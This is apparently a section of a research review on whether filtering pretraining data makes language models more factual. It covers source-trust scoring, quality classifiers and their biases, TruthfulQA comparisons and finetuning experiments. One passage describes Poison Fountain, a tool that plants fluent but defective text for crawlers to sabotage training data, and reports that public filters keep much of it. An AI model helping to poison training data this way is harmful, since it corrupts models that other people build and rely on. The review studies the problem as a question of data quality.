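The second step matters because extraction programs introduce far more errors than web pages contain. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with eight pages and five programs. Four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. The programs misread so many pages that a simple count of their reports is tied, with 12 for each nationality. On one of the pages that list him as Kenyan, a poor program reports "USA". The better programs don't, so the evidence that the page says "USA" adds up to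 a score of −9.4, which corresponds to a probability of almost zero. After the method discounts such misreadings, four pages support "USA" and two support "Kenya", and the probability of "USA" is 99.5%.

### A worked example with three sites

Suppose the programs read every page correctly, each site starts with an accuracy of 0.8, and each fact has ten possible wrong values. Sites A and B both state that Marie Curie was born in 1867 and that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. Site C swaps the last two digits and gives 1876 and 1898. Only A and C date the discovery of penicillin, with A giving 1928 and C giving 1982.

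Each site's vote is ln(10 × 0.8/0.2) = 3.69, which multiplies the weight of a value by 40. For Curie's birth, 1867 has a weight of 40 × 40 = 1,600, and 1876 has a weight of 40. Each of the nine values that no site gives has a weight of 1. The probability of 1867 is 1,600/1,649, or 97%. The calculation for the Eiffel Tower is the same. For penicillin, the two dates have equal weight and a probability of 45% each.

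The method then averages these probabilities for each site. B scores 0.97 because both of its facts are probably true, while C scores 0.17. In the second round, A's vote multiplies a value's weight by 39 and C's by 2, which breaks the tie over penicillin.

| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Accuracy of B | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy of C | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
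| Probability that 1928 is right | – | 45% | 78% |

B has no date for penicillin, but its agreement with A on the other two facts helped settle the date. The example also shows why small sources need merging, since C's score is already close to zero after three mistakes.

### How well the scores held up

Dong and colleagues applied the method to 2.8 billion facts extracted from more than two billion pages. At least five facts were reliably extracted from 119 million pages, fewer than 6% of the total, and from 5.6 million of 26 million websites. Just over half of those 5.6 million websites scored above 0.8. The scores clustered around 0.8, but this is also the method's default starting value, so they are weak evidence that a typical website gets one fact in five wrong.

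There was no list of correct scores for websites, so the researchers tested the method indirectly. They first compared its ratings of individual claims with Freebase, a large public database. They measured how well it ranked true claims above false ones, with 1 as a perfect score. The method scored 0.44 when every site started at the default accuracy and 0.69 when the starting accuracies came from Freebase. Part of that gain may be circular, because Freebase also supplied the test labels. An older method that did not separate misreadings from false statements scored 0.63 when it also started with accuracies from Freebase.

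The researchers also checked 100 websites with scores above 0.9 by hand, looking at ten facts from each. They judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. The other 15 failed for reasons other than false facts, mostly because their facts were trivial. On one Hindi film site, for example, the facts were only that the films were in Hindi. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites had a high PageRank, Google's measure of how prominently other pages link to a page, so the method found accurate sites that a popularity score would miss. Among 15 well-known gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by Knowledge-Based Trust.

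These results are encouraging for sites with high scores. They give little indication of how many accurate sites the method marked down, since the gossip sites were not a random sample of low scorers. The facts were also simple ones that Freebase had a field for, such as birthplaces and nationalities, and it had no field for a claim like "Magnets relieve arthritis". A health website could get a good score for correctly listing where its doctors were born, even if its articles recommend bleach as a treatment. Dong and colleagues recognise part of this problem and suggest leaving out facts that are irrelevant to a site's main topic.

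### Copied errors

The method relies on sources being independent. If two sites with separate authors give the same date, their agreement is good evidence for it, because they are unlikely to have made the same mistake by chance. If one site copied the other, the copy adds no evidence, but the formula still counts it.

Suppose two more sites, D and E, copy all three of C's wrong dates. This reverses the result, because the false date, 1876, now has a weight of 40 × 40 × 40 = 64,000 against 1,600 for 1867, which gives it a probability of 98%. After one round, the method estimates an accuracy of 0.98 for the three sites with false dates and 0.02 for A and B. Further rounds widen the gap, because each one gives more weight to the sites already rated as more accurate.

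Starting from a trusted database can prevent this. If C, D and E started at 0.2 because Freebase showed they were often wrong, their three votes together would multiply a value's weight by only about 16, and the correct dates would win easily. This works only if the database covers enough facts on those sites, and popular myths are often about matters it doesn't cover.

Dong and colleagues acknowledged that detecting copies among billions of web sources was still an open problem. A corpus developer can remove near-identical pages, as FineWeb's developers did, but people usually retell a myth in their own words. If thousands of bloggers have picked up a myth from one another, this method counts their posts as thousands of separate confirmations. It is therefore better at catching scattered errors, such as C's swapped digits before anyone copied them, than systematic ones.

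### What quality filters select

Most language model developers use filters that don't check facts. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 selects text that resembles a reference collection. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from OpenAI's description. They took 240 million words of reference text from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and another 240 million words from an unselected part of Common Crawl. They trained a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart by their words, and it classified 91.7% of the test text correctly. A new document's quality score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the document belongs with the reference collection.

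Other filters select for different features. *Essential-Web v1.0* reports that DCLM-baseline, an open corpus of 3.6 trillion tokens, was filtered with a classifier trained on answers to instructions and on posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple language. Only the highest-scoring 10% of documents were kept. FineWeb-Edu's classifier predicts the grades a language model would give documents for educational value.

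All of these features may correlate somewhat with accuracy. Encyclopedias contain fewer errors than advertisements, and a person who takes the trouble to explain something has often checked it first. But the classifiers learn the style and subject of the preferred text, so a myth written in the style of an encyclopedia can score higher than a correct answer full of slang.

### Testing a filter against the factuality of news

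Gururangan and colleagues tested whether the GPT-3-style filter favours accurate text. If it does, articles from reliable news outlets should score higher than articles from unreliable ones. They used Baly and colleagues' ratings to choose popular outlets with a range of political leanings, and collected 9,900 articles from outlets with high factuality and 7,700 from outlets with low factuality. They scored every article with the filter and compared the two groups using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

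The researchers found no significant difference (*p* = 0.085) in a large sample. With this many articles, that *p*-value corresponds to a largest gap of about two percentage points, so the filter would have kept almost the same share of articles from reliable and unreliable outlets at any cutoff.

Each article inherited its outlet's rating, and unreliable outlets also publish plenty of true articles, which would make a real difference harder to detect. The test also covered only news articles, which had much the same style. The filter could still favour accuracy across the web as a whole by preferring news to spam, but this test doesn't support the hope that it will separate good journalism from imitations of it.

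Other factors affected the scores far more. Among opinion pieces in American school newspapers, using a first- or second-person pronoun lowered the score by five percentage points, and doubling an article's length raised it by nine. The researchers also scored 12,100 essays from an English exam. The filter's scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12) but varied greatly with the essay question. Essays scored very high when the question was whether advertisements make products seem better than they are, and low when it was about travelling in a group.

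### Filters that rate accuracy by name

Some newer raters include accuracy or correctness among their criteria. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DataMan*, trained a model to give documents 14 ratings, including one for "Accuracy". The instructions define accuracy as few grammar, referential and spelling errors and accurate expression. A well-edited page that claims vaccines contain microchips could therefore get the top Accuracy rating.

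The definition follows from how the researchers chose their criteria. They took documents that a language model found unusually easy or hard to predict and asked GPT-4 to explain why. Garbled characters and mixed languages make a text hard to predict, but a false statement in fluent English often doesn't. GPT-4 then rated 35,700 documents, which cost $13,858, and the researchers trained a much smaller model to reproduce its ratings.

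Peng and colleagues validated GPT-4's ratings on 20 documents, half clearly good and half clearly bad. The ratings matched the majority view of five human annotators more than 95% of the time. For accuracy, the good examples came from sources such as academic journals and technical manuals, and the bad ones from social media posts, personal blogs and informal emails. The test is easy, and a rater could pass it by recognising formal writing. Peng and colleagues call the validation subjective and hope others will develop a more rigorous one.

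Essential AI's taxonomy comes closer to an accuracy rating. One of its 12 categories is "Technical Correctness", and all 23.6 billion documents have a label for it. The company had a large model, Qwen2.5-32B, label about 100 million documents, then trained a model with half a billion parameters on those labels. To validate the labels, it compared them with labels from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 2,017 random documents and 871 documents about science and technology.

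The results are in Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On technical correctness, the large model's kappa was 0.52 on the random documents and 0.51 on the scientific ones, its lowest score in any category. The small model reached 0.72 and 0.75, even though it was trained on the large model's labels. It may have learned the general pattern in those labels without reproducing the more erratic ones.

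Even 0.75 measures only agreement among language models, because Essential AI used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of human experts. If both models label a myth as accurate, a rater that makes the same mistake will appear correct. The small model also judges each document from its text alone, and a model of that size can't store much medical or historical knowledge, so it probably relies heavily on signs of careful writing. An auditor could test this by comparing the claim error rates of documents with high and low ratings.

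### Defective text that passes the filters

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies opposition to generative AI, including tools that people use to sabotage its training data. One of these, Poison Fountain, supplies web crawlers with normal-looking text and code that contain deliberate errors. The researchers collected 2,000 of its outputs. They examined 322 by hand and found at least one defect, such as a false fact or broken logic, in 68% of them. One output was a fluent baseball report about the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist.

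The team then rebuilt four public filtering pipelines. The StarCoder2 pipeline, which filters code, kept 93.6% of the code from Poison Fountain and 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. It barely changed the share of Poison Fountain code that was defective, which was 66.5% before filtering and 65.2% afterwards in the hand-checked sample.

The other three pipelines are for prose. Much of Poison Fountain's text imitates technical documentation, so the fairest comparison is with real documentation. The table shows how much of each kind of text the pipelines kept.

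| Pipeline | Poison Fountain text | Real technical documentation | Unfiltered web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 50.8% | 55.3% | 15.3% |
| FineWeb | 13.0% | 0.3% | 8.7% |
| DCLM-baseline | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

C4's pipeline kept real and defective documentation at similar rates, and FineWeb's kept much more of the defective kind. The figures for unfiltered pages are low partly because only 28.1% of those pages were in English. DCLM-baseline's pipeline removed nearly everything, including the real documentation. Most of the Poison Fountain text that the pipelines rejected had broken a rule that most words must contain a letter, which is unrelated to whether the text is true.

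Classifiers did no better than rules. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave Poison Fountain text an average educational-value score of 1.21, compared with 1.14 for ordinary FineWeb text. DCLM-baseline's classifier, used alone, would have kept 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text and 11.2% of real English web pages.

Zhang and colleagues didn't check the real code and documentation for defects by hand, so the comparison text may contain some too. They also tested public pipelines, and AI companies may have better ones. Still, the study is stronger evidence than the news test, because people checked a sample of the defective documents instead of relying on a rating of the publisher. The study also casts doubt on using language models to label defective documents. When the researchers gave six models the same instructions as the human annotators, the models' labels agreed with the human ones at a kappa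 of only 0.16 to 0.57, compared with 0.92 among the humans.

### What filters remove by mistake

A filter that doesn't select for accuracy can remove nearly all of some kinds of accurate text. In Zhang and colleagues' test, FineWeb's pipeline discarded 99.7% of the real technical documentation, which came from seven open-source software projects. The GPT-3-style filter's scores depend strongly on subject matter. Among the school newspapers' opinion pieces, it scored articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election 35 percentage points higher than articles about food, and articles about sport 25 points higher. It also scored Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and drama lower than fan fiction. Such losses narrow what a model can learn, though whether they make it better or worse is a separate question.

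Gururangan and colleagues compared the average scores of newspapers from 968 American high schools. Newspapers from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. The individual effects were small. Doubling local home values went with a one-point rise in score, as did a 17-percentage-point increase in the share of adults with a degree. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. But the differences are systematic, so a strict cutoff would remove a larger share of writing from poor and rural areas, even if the developer didn't intend it.

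Dialect can also affect which documents filters remove. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) ran 16 filters on web text in African American Language and in the mainstream English associated with white Americans. Thirteen were more likely to remove the African American Language texts. The paper also estimated that these texts made up 0.03% of the documents in FineWeb but only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, about a thirtieth of the share. The difference suggests that selecting for educational value removes nearly all of them.

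These figures depend on an unreliable detector. Three native speakers checked a sample of the texts it had picked out of C4, and found features of African American English in just 23% of those where the detector was at least 90% confident. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names, which a good filter ought to remove, so some of the apparent bias may be the correct removal of junk. Dodge and colleagues used the same detector when they found that C4's list of banned words removed 42% of documents in African American English, so their earlier finding isn't independent confirmation.

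Filters also change which people a corpus mentions. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, identified about 128,000 mentions of well-known people in each of five samples from Common Crawl and applied seven filters. They sorted the people by gender and by whether they came from Western or formerly colonised countries. The table gives the share of mentions that three of the filters removed.

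| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of banned words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Resemblance to pages recommended on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word list, the same one C4's makers used, removed mentions of women at nearly twice the rate of mentions of men. Much of the lost text was pornography, since the Western women whom the harm filters removed most often were pornographic actors. A developer might want to remove those pages anyway, but doing so leaves less text about women in the corpus. The quality filters removed more mentions of men than of women.

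Stranisci and Hardmeier also examined whether the quality filters removed harmful text, by counting the sentences that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged. The filter that favours pages like those on Reddit kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of the flagged ones. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% and more than 90%, respectively. Both filters therefore made the remaining text slightly more toxic on average. Developers rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to repeat such checks on commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones mostly describe their filters in general terms and come with neither the code nor the filtered data.

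## Whether filtering changes factuality: the measured effects

Common quality filters barely select for accuracy, but training on filtered text might still make a model more factual, for example because the filters remove advertisements and keep encyclopedias. No published study appears to have measured the effect of filtering for accuracy itself, which would mean pretraining one model on a corpus with its false or unreliable text removed and another on comparable text that still contains it, then testing both on misconceptions. The available evidence comes from filters with other aims, further training on encyclopedias, and finetuning (a shorter stage of training on a small dataset after pretraining).

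### What a fair test needs

Suppose a model trained on filtered text gives fewer false answers than one trained on the whole corpus. Researchers can credit this to the accuracy of the text only if the comparison meets five conditions:

- Equal training: both models see the same number of tokens, because extra training changes scores by itself.
- Matched topic and style: a filter that keeps more science lessons may improve science answers simply because the model reads more science.
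- A filter that targets accuracy: the claim error rate should be measurably lower after filtering.
- Repeated runs: two models trained in the same way on different samples of one corpus get slightly different scores.
- Tests of both knowledge and misconceptions: a model can learn more birthplaces and still repeat the myth about cracking knuckles.

Researchers who compare filters usually meet the first condition. In *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026), for example, every method ranks the documents in the same pool of 150 billion tokens, and a model then trains on that method's top 30 billion. The six tests include trivia questions and a broad exam, but none covers misconceptions. Other recent studies of data selection use mostly the same tests.

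### Two comparisons on TruthfulQA

Two papers mainly about labelling documents with their sources also report the effects of selecting documents by quality instead, and both give TruthfulQA scores.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens from DCLM-baseline. For a second model, they ran the DCLM quality classifier over 250 billion tokens from the same corpus and kept the top 70% of documents. They trained a third model on 80 billion more tokens without the extra selection.

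| Training text | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 billion tokens | 35.2 | 36.1 | 55.7 |
| 160 billion tokens, further selected | 37.8 | 37.2 | 56.0 |
| 240 billion tokens | 37.8 | 37.1 | 56.7 |

Selection raised the TruthfulQA score by 2.6 points, or about 21 of the 817 questions. But 50% more training on unselected text raised it by the same amount. The corpus had already passed through the same classifier once, so a second pass may have had little left to improve.

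In *KoCo*, Li, Cai and Shen (2026) took a model that Gao and colleagues had trained with source labels and trained it on another 8 billion tokens from the same corpus. The model scored 35.24 on TruthfulQA when the added text was chosen at random and 35.53 when it came from the top half by quality score, a difference equivalent to two or three questions. Both versions did worse than the starting model, which scored 36.33. Selection made more difference on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, where the model scored 63.3 with the selected text and 59.5 with random text.

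### How much of the difference could be chance

A different set of 817 questions would have produced somewhat different scores. If a model answers about 36% of questions correctly and two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

√(2 × 0.36 × 0.64 / 817) ≈ 2.4 points.

Gao and colleagues' gain is 1.1 standard errors and Li and colleagues' is about 0.1. A gain would have to reach roughly 4.7 points to be significant at the usual 5% level, so neither is clearly distinguishable from chance. (The formula treats each answer as right or wrong. If the evaluators added up the probabilities of the true options instead, the standard error would be somewhat smaller.)

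The errors are probably not independent, since both models answered the same questions and a hard question tends to be hard for both. A paired comparison accounts for this by using only the questions where the verdict changes. If selection corrected 61 answers and spoiled 40, the gain would be 21 questions, or 2.6 points, with a standard error of about √(61 + 40)/817, or 1.2 points. That would be barely significant. If selection corrected 111 answers and spoiled 90, the gain would be the same, but the standard error would be 1.7 points and the result inconclusive. The published averages are not enough to tell which case is closer to the truth. Gao and colleagues have released models from their project, so outsiders may be able to check.

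Pairing doesn't remove random variation between training runs. Gao and colleagues repeated the last 10% of their baseline run with three different portions of text, and the TruthfulQA scores were 35.2, 35.5 and 34.7. That spread of 0.8 points is small compared with a gain of 2.6, but the three versions shared the first 90% of their training, so full runs could differ by more. The score also changes with training choices that have no obvious connection to truth. When the team let the baseline model attend across the boundaries between unrelated documents during training, TruthfulQA rose by 1.5 points while the ten-test average fell by 0.7.

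### A score that falls as models learn

Another weakness of TruthfulQA as a test of small models is that their scores can fall as training continues. Li and colleagues trained a model with 0.3 billion parameters from scratch. After 0.8 billion tokens, it scored 50.7 on TruthfulQA but only 28.9 on an easy science exam, little better than guessing. After 8 billion tokens, its science score had risen to 38.5 and its TruthfulQA score had dropped to 43.4. The TruthfulQA score of Gao and colleagues' larger baseline model also fell, from 39.1 after 16 billion tokens to 35.2 after 160 billion.

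A probable explanation is that a model that has learned almost nothing gives true and false answers similar probabilities, then picks up popular myths as it learns everything else. A filter could therefore raise the TruthfulQA score just by slowing the model's learning. This doesn't seem to have happened in Gao and colleagues' selection experiment, where the MMLU score also rose, but the possibility is a reason to pair a misconception test with a knowledge test.

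### Comparing whole corpora

Gao and colleagues also trained 1.6-billion-parameter models on 160 billion tokens from each of three corpora. RefinedWeb is a web corpus cleaned mainly with rules, and DCLM-baseline is the part of RefinedWeb that scored highest on the quality classifier.

| Corpus | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 32.0 | 31.0 | 50.5 |
| RefinedWeb | 36.7 | 32.4 | 53.2 |
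| DCLM-baseline | 35.2 | 36.1 | 55.7 |

The step from RefinedWeb to DCLM-baseline applies the same classifier much more heavily. It raised the MMLU score by 3.7 points and lowered TruthfulQA by 1.5. The drop could easily be chance, but these results show no sign that a filter that improves exam scores also reduces misconceptions. The step from C4 to RefinedWeb raised TruthfulQA by 4.7 points, which is borderline significant. That gain can't be attributed to the accuracy of the text, because the two corpora differ in many other ways, including the dates of their pages.

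Selecting text for educational value has a clearer effect on school knowledge. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) compared models with a billion parameters, each trained on 30 billion tokens. The model trained on randomly selected text scored 39.2 on ARC-Easy, a school science exam, and 64.8 on SciQ, another set of science questions. The model trained on text chosen by FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored 48.3 and 69. Both scored 26.0 on MMLU, where guessing gives 25, so they were too small for that exam to show a difference. The science gains are large, but text chosen for educational value presumably contains more science, and this comparison can't separate the effect of more science from that of any gain in accuracy.

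Filtering out a topic can greatly reduce a model's knowledge of it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), researchers removed medical text from pretraining, and the resulting models scored near chance on two medical exams without losing much elsewhere. Filtering also became more effective as the training runs got larger. An accuracy filter that happened to discard most text on a subject could similarly damage a model's knowledge of that subject, even if every document it kept was correct.

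### Whether large models need filters at all

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five filters, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text. They trained models of different sizes on each version for different lengths of time, repeating the text where necessary. The smallest models did better with most of the filters. But once a model had at least 330 million parameters and trained for long enough, it did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the filtered versions. Adding documents whose words were in random order also eventually helped such a model.

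The researchers estimate that, for a full pool of 240 trillion tokens, training on raw text would start to outperform training on RefinedWeb-filtered text at about 10³⁰ computing operations. That is around 2,000 times their figure for the largest pretraining runs, so filters remain useful for now.

The result concerns loss, which a model can lower by predicting myths more accurately. Mohri and colleagues recognise this. They expect irrelevant text to do little harm to a large model, but think that enough sentences such as "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would teach it the wrong capital.

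They also briefly checked how common such text is. For exam questions in four subjects, they searched Common Crawl for documents with matching keywords and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each one supported or contradicted the right answer. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 documents per question supported it and 0.23 contradicted it. In world religions, the figures were 5.89 and zero. Exam answers in these subjects therefore have support ratios above 90%. Popular misconceptions are different. In Dolma, 61% of the documents that took a side on whether fluoride causes cancer said that it does.

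### When removing text should help

Mohri and colleagues also derive a formula for when a filter improves an answer. It assumes that a large, well-trained model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the relevant text, with documents that resemble the question counting for more. Let *P* be the share of that text with the right answer. Let *r* be the fraction of wrong documents that the filter keeps, divided by the fraction of right documents that it keeps. The loss on the right answer then falls by

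−ln(*P* + (1 − *P*) × *r*).

If *r* is 1, the logarithm is zero and filtering changes nothing, however much text it removes. The answer improves if *r* is below 1 and gets worse if it is above 1. The table applies this to the vaccine and autism claim in Dolma, where 69% of the documents that state a position are correct, and to a fact that 95% of documents state correctly. The fractions kept are invented for the example.

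| Filter | Right before | Wrong text kept | Right text kept | Right after | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores accuracy | 69% | 50% | 50% | 69% | 0 |
| Favours accurate text | 69% | 40% | 80% | 82% | 0.17 |
| Drops news, including rebuttals | 69% | 80% | 60% | 62% | −0.10 |
| Favours accurate text | 95% | 40% | 80% | 97% | 0.03 |

The formula would explain why filters have had so little visible effect on misconceptions. When Zhang and colleagues tested C4's filters, they found that the filters kept deliberately defective documentation almost as often as real documentation, which makes *r* about 0.9. The formula also suggests that an accuracy filter would have the most effect on disputed claims and very little on ordinary facts, because most text about ordinary facts is already right. It is a simplified model that the researchers devised to explain their results, and nobody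 has tested its predictions on misconceptions.

### Training on encyclopedias

A developer can also train a model further on unusually accurate text, instead of removing inaccurate text. In an early attempt, described in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) further trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia alone. They then had it continue thousands of opening sentences and counted the names, places and dates in its text that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. The extra training did not reduce the error rate, which was 52.4% before and 52.5% after.

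The test should have favoured a model trained on Wikipedia, since it also used Wikipedia to check the answers. But the original corpus already included factual text such as Wikipedia, so the model may have had little new to learn. Changing the format did help. Putting the article's title before each sentence reduced the error rate to 34.4%, and also training the model only on the second half of each sentence, where the facts tend to come, reduced it to 31.6%.

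Some of this improvement may come from how it was measured, since a model that repeats the title more often will produce more names that the article contains. The share of outputs that a Wikipedia sentence clearly supported rose less impressively, from 2.8% after ordinary training on Wikipedia to 7.6% with both changes. Model size also mattered. A model with 530 billion parameters, pretrained on the same text as the smaller one, had an error rate of 33.3%.

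Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, come closest to testing accuracy directly. The Tencent team used a language model to extract 312.7 million facts from 6.7 million Wikipedia articles. The same model checked each fact against its source passage, discarded the unsupported ones, and wrote summaries, paraphrases and question-answer pairs based on the rest. The team then continued pretraining OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 20 billion tokens of this synthetic text. They also trained versions with parts of the method missing. PopQA, like SimpleQA, consists of short factual questions, and its subjects range from famous to obscure.

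| Added training text | SimpleQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.63 | 23.06 |
| Full method | 5.63 | 29.80 |
| Full method without the check for unsupported facts | 5.49 | 29.77 |
| Questions and answers only, all facts | 5.32 | 27.03 |
| Questions and answers only, half the facts | 4.77 | 24.84 |

The versions with and without the check had equal training and nearly identical topics and style, and the check targets accuracy. Leaving it out lowered the PopQA score by 0.03 points, where the standard error for a difference is about half a point. Halving the number of facts lowered the score by 2.2 points. The number of facts in the text therefore affected recall much more than whether a few of them were wrong.

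However, the check may have had little to remove. In a hand-checked sample of 500 articles, 94.1% of the extracted facts were correct. The check also accepts any error in Wikipedia itself, and the errors it catches are probably scattered slips. A few of those are less likely to mislead a model than a myth repeated on thousands of pages. *PretrainRL* (2026) argues that factual hallucination stems from uneven coverage in the corpus, and that noisy or polluted data is not a fundamental cause. The filtering experiment fits that view for obscure facts, but it did not test misconceptions.

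How the text presented its facts also mattered. Two older methods of rewriting the same Wikipedia articles scored 25.74 and 26.42 on PopQA, compared with 29.80 for the full method, with the same number of training tokens. Most of the benefit was on obscure subjects. Accuracy rose from 25.1% to 38.2% for subjects with fewer than 100 page views a month, but fell slightly, from 50.6% to 49.9%, for those with more than 10,000. A model with 32 billion parameters showed a similar pattern, with a larger overall gain on PopQA, from 29.17 to 37.22. Popular myths tend to concern well-known subjects, so better recall of obscure facts may do little to correct them.

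### Finetuning on accurate claims

The most carefully controlled evidence on accuracy filters comes from finetuning. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested three chat models with about 7 billion parameters each on biographies, plots of books and films, and definitions of medical terms. The researchers varied where the training text came from and how they filtered its claims.

The text came from Wikipedia or from the model itself. The researchers split it into atomic claims and tried three filters. An external filter kept the claims that a checking model judged to be supported by the Wikipedia text. An internal filter used a simple classifier to predict whether a claim was true from the model's internal activity while processing it. A random filter selected claims without regard to truth. The researchers then merged the remaining claims back into prose, matched the number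 of claims across the main conditions, and ran each condition three times. If no claims remained, they replaced the answer with a refusal.

These are the results for one model, Mistral 7B, on biographies:

| Training text and filter | Correct claims | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia, unfiltered | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia, internal filter | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
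| Model's own text, random filter | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Model's own text, external filter | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Model's own text, internal filter | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

The random filter accounts for about half of the improvement, so much of the gain comes from shorter answers and more refusals. The external filter adds another 16 points. It beat the random filter by 7 to 20 points across all nine combinations of model and subject. This is good evidence that removing unsupported claims from finetuning text makes a model's answers more accurate. However, the same checking model filtered the text and graded the answers, which may inflate the result.

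Yet training on unfiltered Wikipedia, the most accurate text, produced less accurate models than training on the model's own text after external filtering, in all nine combinations. On plots, two of the three models made a larger share of false claims after training on the real summaries than before any finetuning. The internal filter matched or beat the external one in every case, although the text it selected was less accurate. The researchers' explanation is that finetuning a model on facts it didn't already know teaches it to make statements about unfamiliar subjects, even when it has to invent them.

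The finetuned models also make far fewer claims. Before finetuning, Mistral made about 19 correct claims per biography and 44 incorrect ones. After finetuning with the best method, it made about 8 correct claims and 2.5 incorrect ones, and it refused to answer 29% of the time. A developer who wants reliable answers may accept that tradeoff, but finetuning hasn't given the model more knowledge.

This is weaker evidence about pretraining. The finetuning lasted only 500 steps and adjusted a small set of added parameters, so it mainly changed which parts of its existing knowledge the model expressed. A model acquires most of that knowledge during pretraining. The advice to avoid unfamiliar facts can't apply to pretraining, because every fact is unfamiliar at the start. Pretraining on ordinary web text also doesn't replace false passages with refusals, so a pretraining filter wouldn't teach a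 model to decline in the same way. Finally, the study measured correct claims about people, plots and medical terms but didn't test popular misconceptions.

An accuracy filter has also helped models that describe images. *OVFact* (2025) removed captions that mentioned things missing from the picture. In sample outputs, a model trained on the remaining fifth of the captions made fewer false statements than one trained on all of them, without giving less detail. This success may not carry over to text, because a sentence on a web page usually doesn't have its evidence beside it, as a caption does.

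### The experiment that is missing

The table sets the main studies against the conditions for a fair test. All of them tested knowledge of some kind.

| Study | Equal training | Matched topic and style | Filter targets accuracy | Repeated runs | Tests misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, selection | Yes | No | No | Last 10% of baseline only | Yes |
| Li and colleagues, selection | Yes | No | No | None reported | Yes |
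| Lee and colleagues, Wikipedia | No | No | Indirectly, by choice of source | None reported | No |
| Wang and colleagues, fact check | Yes | Yes | Yes, against Wikipedia | None reported | No |
| *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, external filter | Yes | Yes | Yes, against Wikipedia | Three | No |

Cost is one likely reason for the gap. Gao and colleagues needed 1,536 hours on H100 graphics chips to train a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens. Three runs on each of two corpora would take about 9,200 hours, or roughly $28,000 if an hour costs $3. To check the text, the searches for evidence alone would cost about $53 million at the rates assumed earlier for FineWeb.

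A targeted version would be much cheaper. Researchers could choose 400 misconceptions, search the corpus for documents that endorse 200 of them, and replace those documents with ones that are similar in topic and style but don't endorse the misconceptions. For the control corpus, they would replace the same number of randomly chosen documents on those topics. They would then ask both sets of models about all 400 misconceptions and a few thousand ordinary facts. If filtering works as the formula predicts, the models should differ on the 200 targeted misconceptions and hardly at all on the rest.

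With 200 questions and independent errors, the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 13 or 14 points. Removing nearly all the support for a myth could plausibly have an effect that large. If an ordinary quality filter changed the score by two points, they would need around 9,000 questions to have the same chance of detecting it, 11 times as many as TruthfulQA contains.

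## What deliberately added false text does to a model

Several teams have added falsehoods to a model's training text. In the best of these experiments, two copies of a model train on the same text, except that one gets false statements where the other gets true ones. If only the first copy repeats the falsehoods, and repeated runs give the same result, the added text is the cause. Comparing models' answers with support ratios can't establish this, because how well known a myth is may affect both.

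These experiments are better evidence of the harm from adding false text than of the benefit from cleaning a corpus. Suppose 95 passages about a fact are right and five are wrong, and a model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the passages. Adding 95 wrong passages would cut the probability of the right answer from 95% to 49%, but removing the five original errors instead would raise it only from 95% to 100%. Most of the experiments also give a finished model the false text in a concentrated burst, whereas the errors in a web corpus are scattered.

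### Random and systematic errors

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch to test whether they prefer correct answers when the corpus contains equal numbers of right and wrong ones. His main corpora contain 5,000 maths problems, such as equations to solve and expressions to factor. Each problem appears once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contain random errors in one version and follow a single false rule for each type of problem in the other. For example, if the rule were to add one to every product, 6 × 7 would always be 43.

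He measured the models' preference as a share:

share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + Σ *P*(false))

The sum covers every wrong solution the software could have produced for the problem, and there are 12 of these on average when the errors are random. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores exactly 50%.

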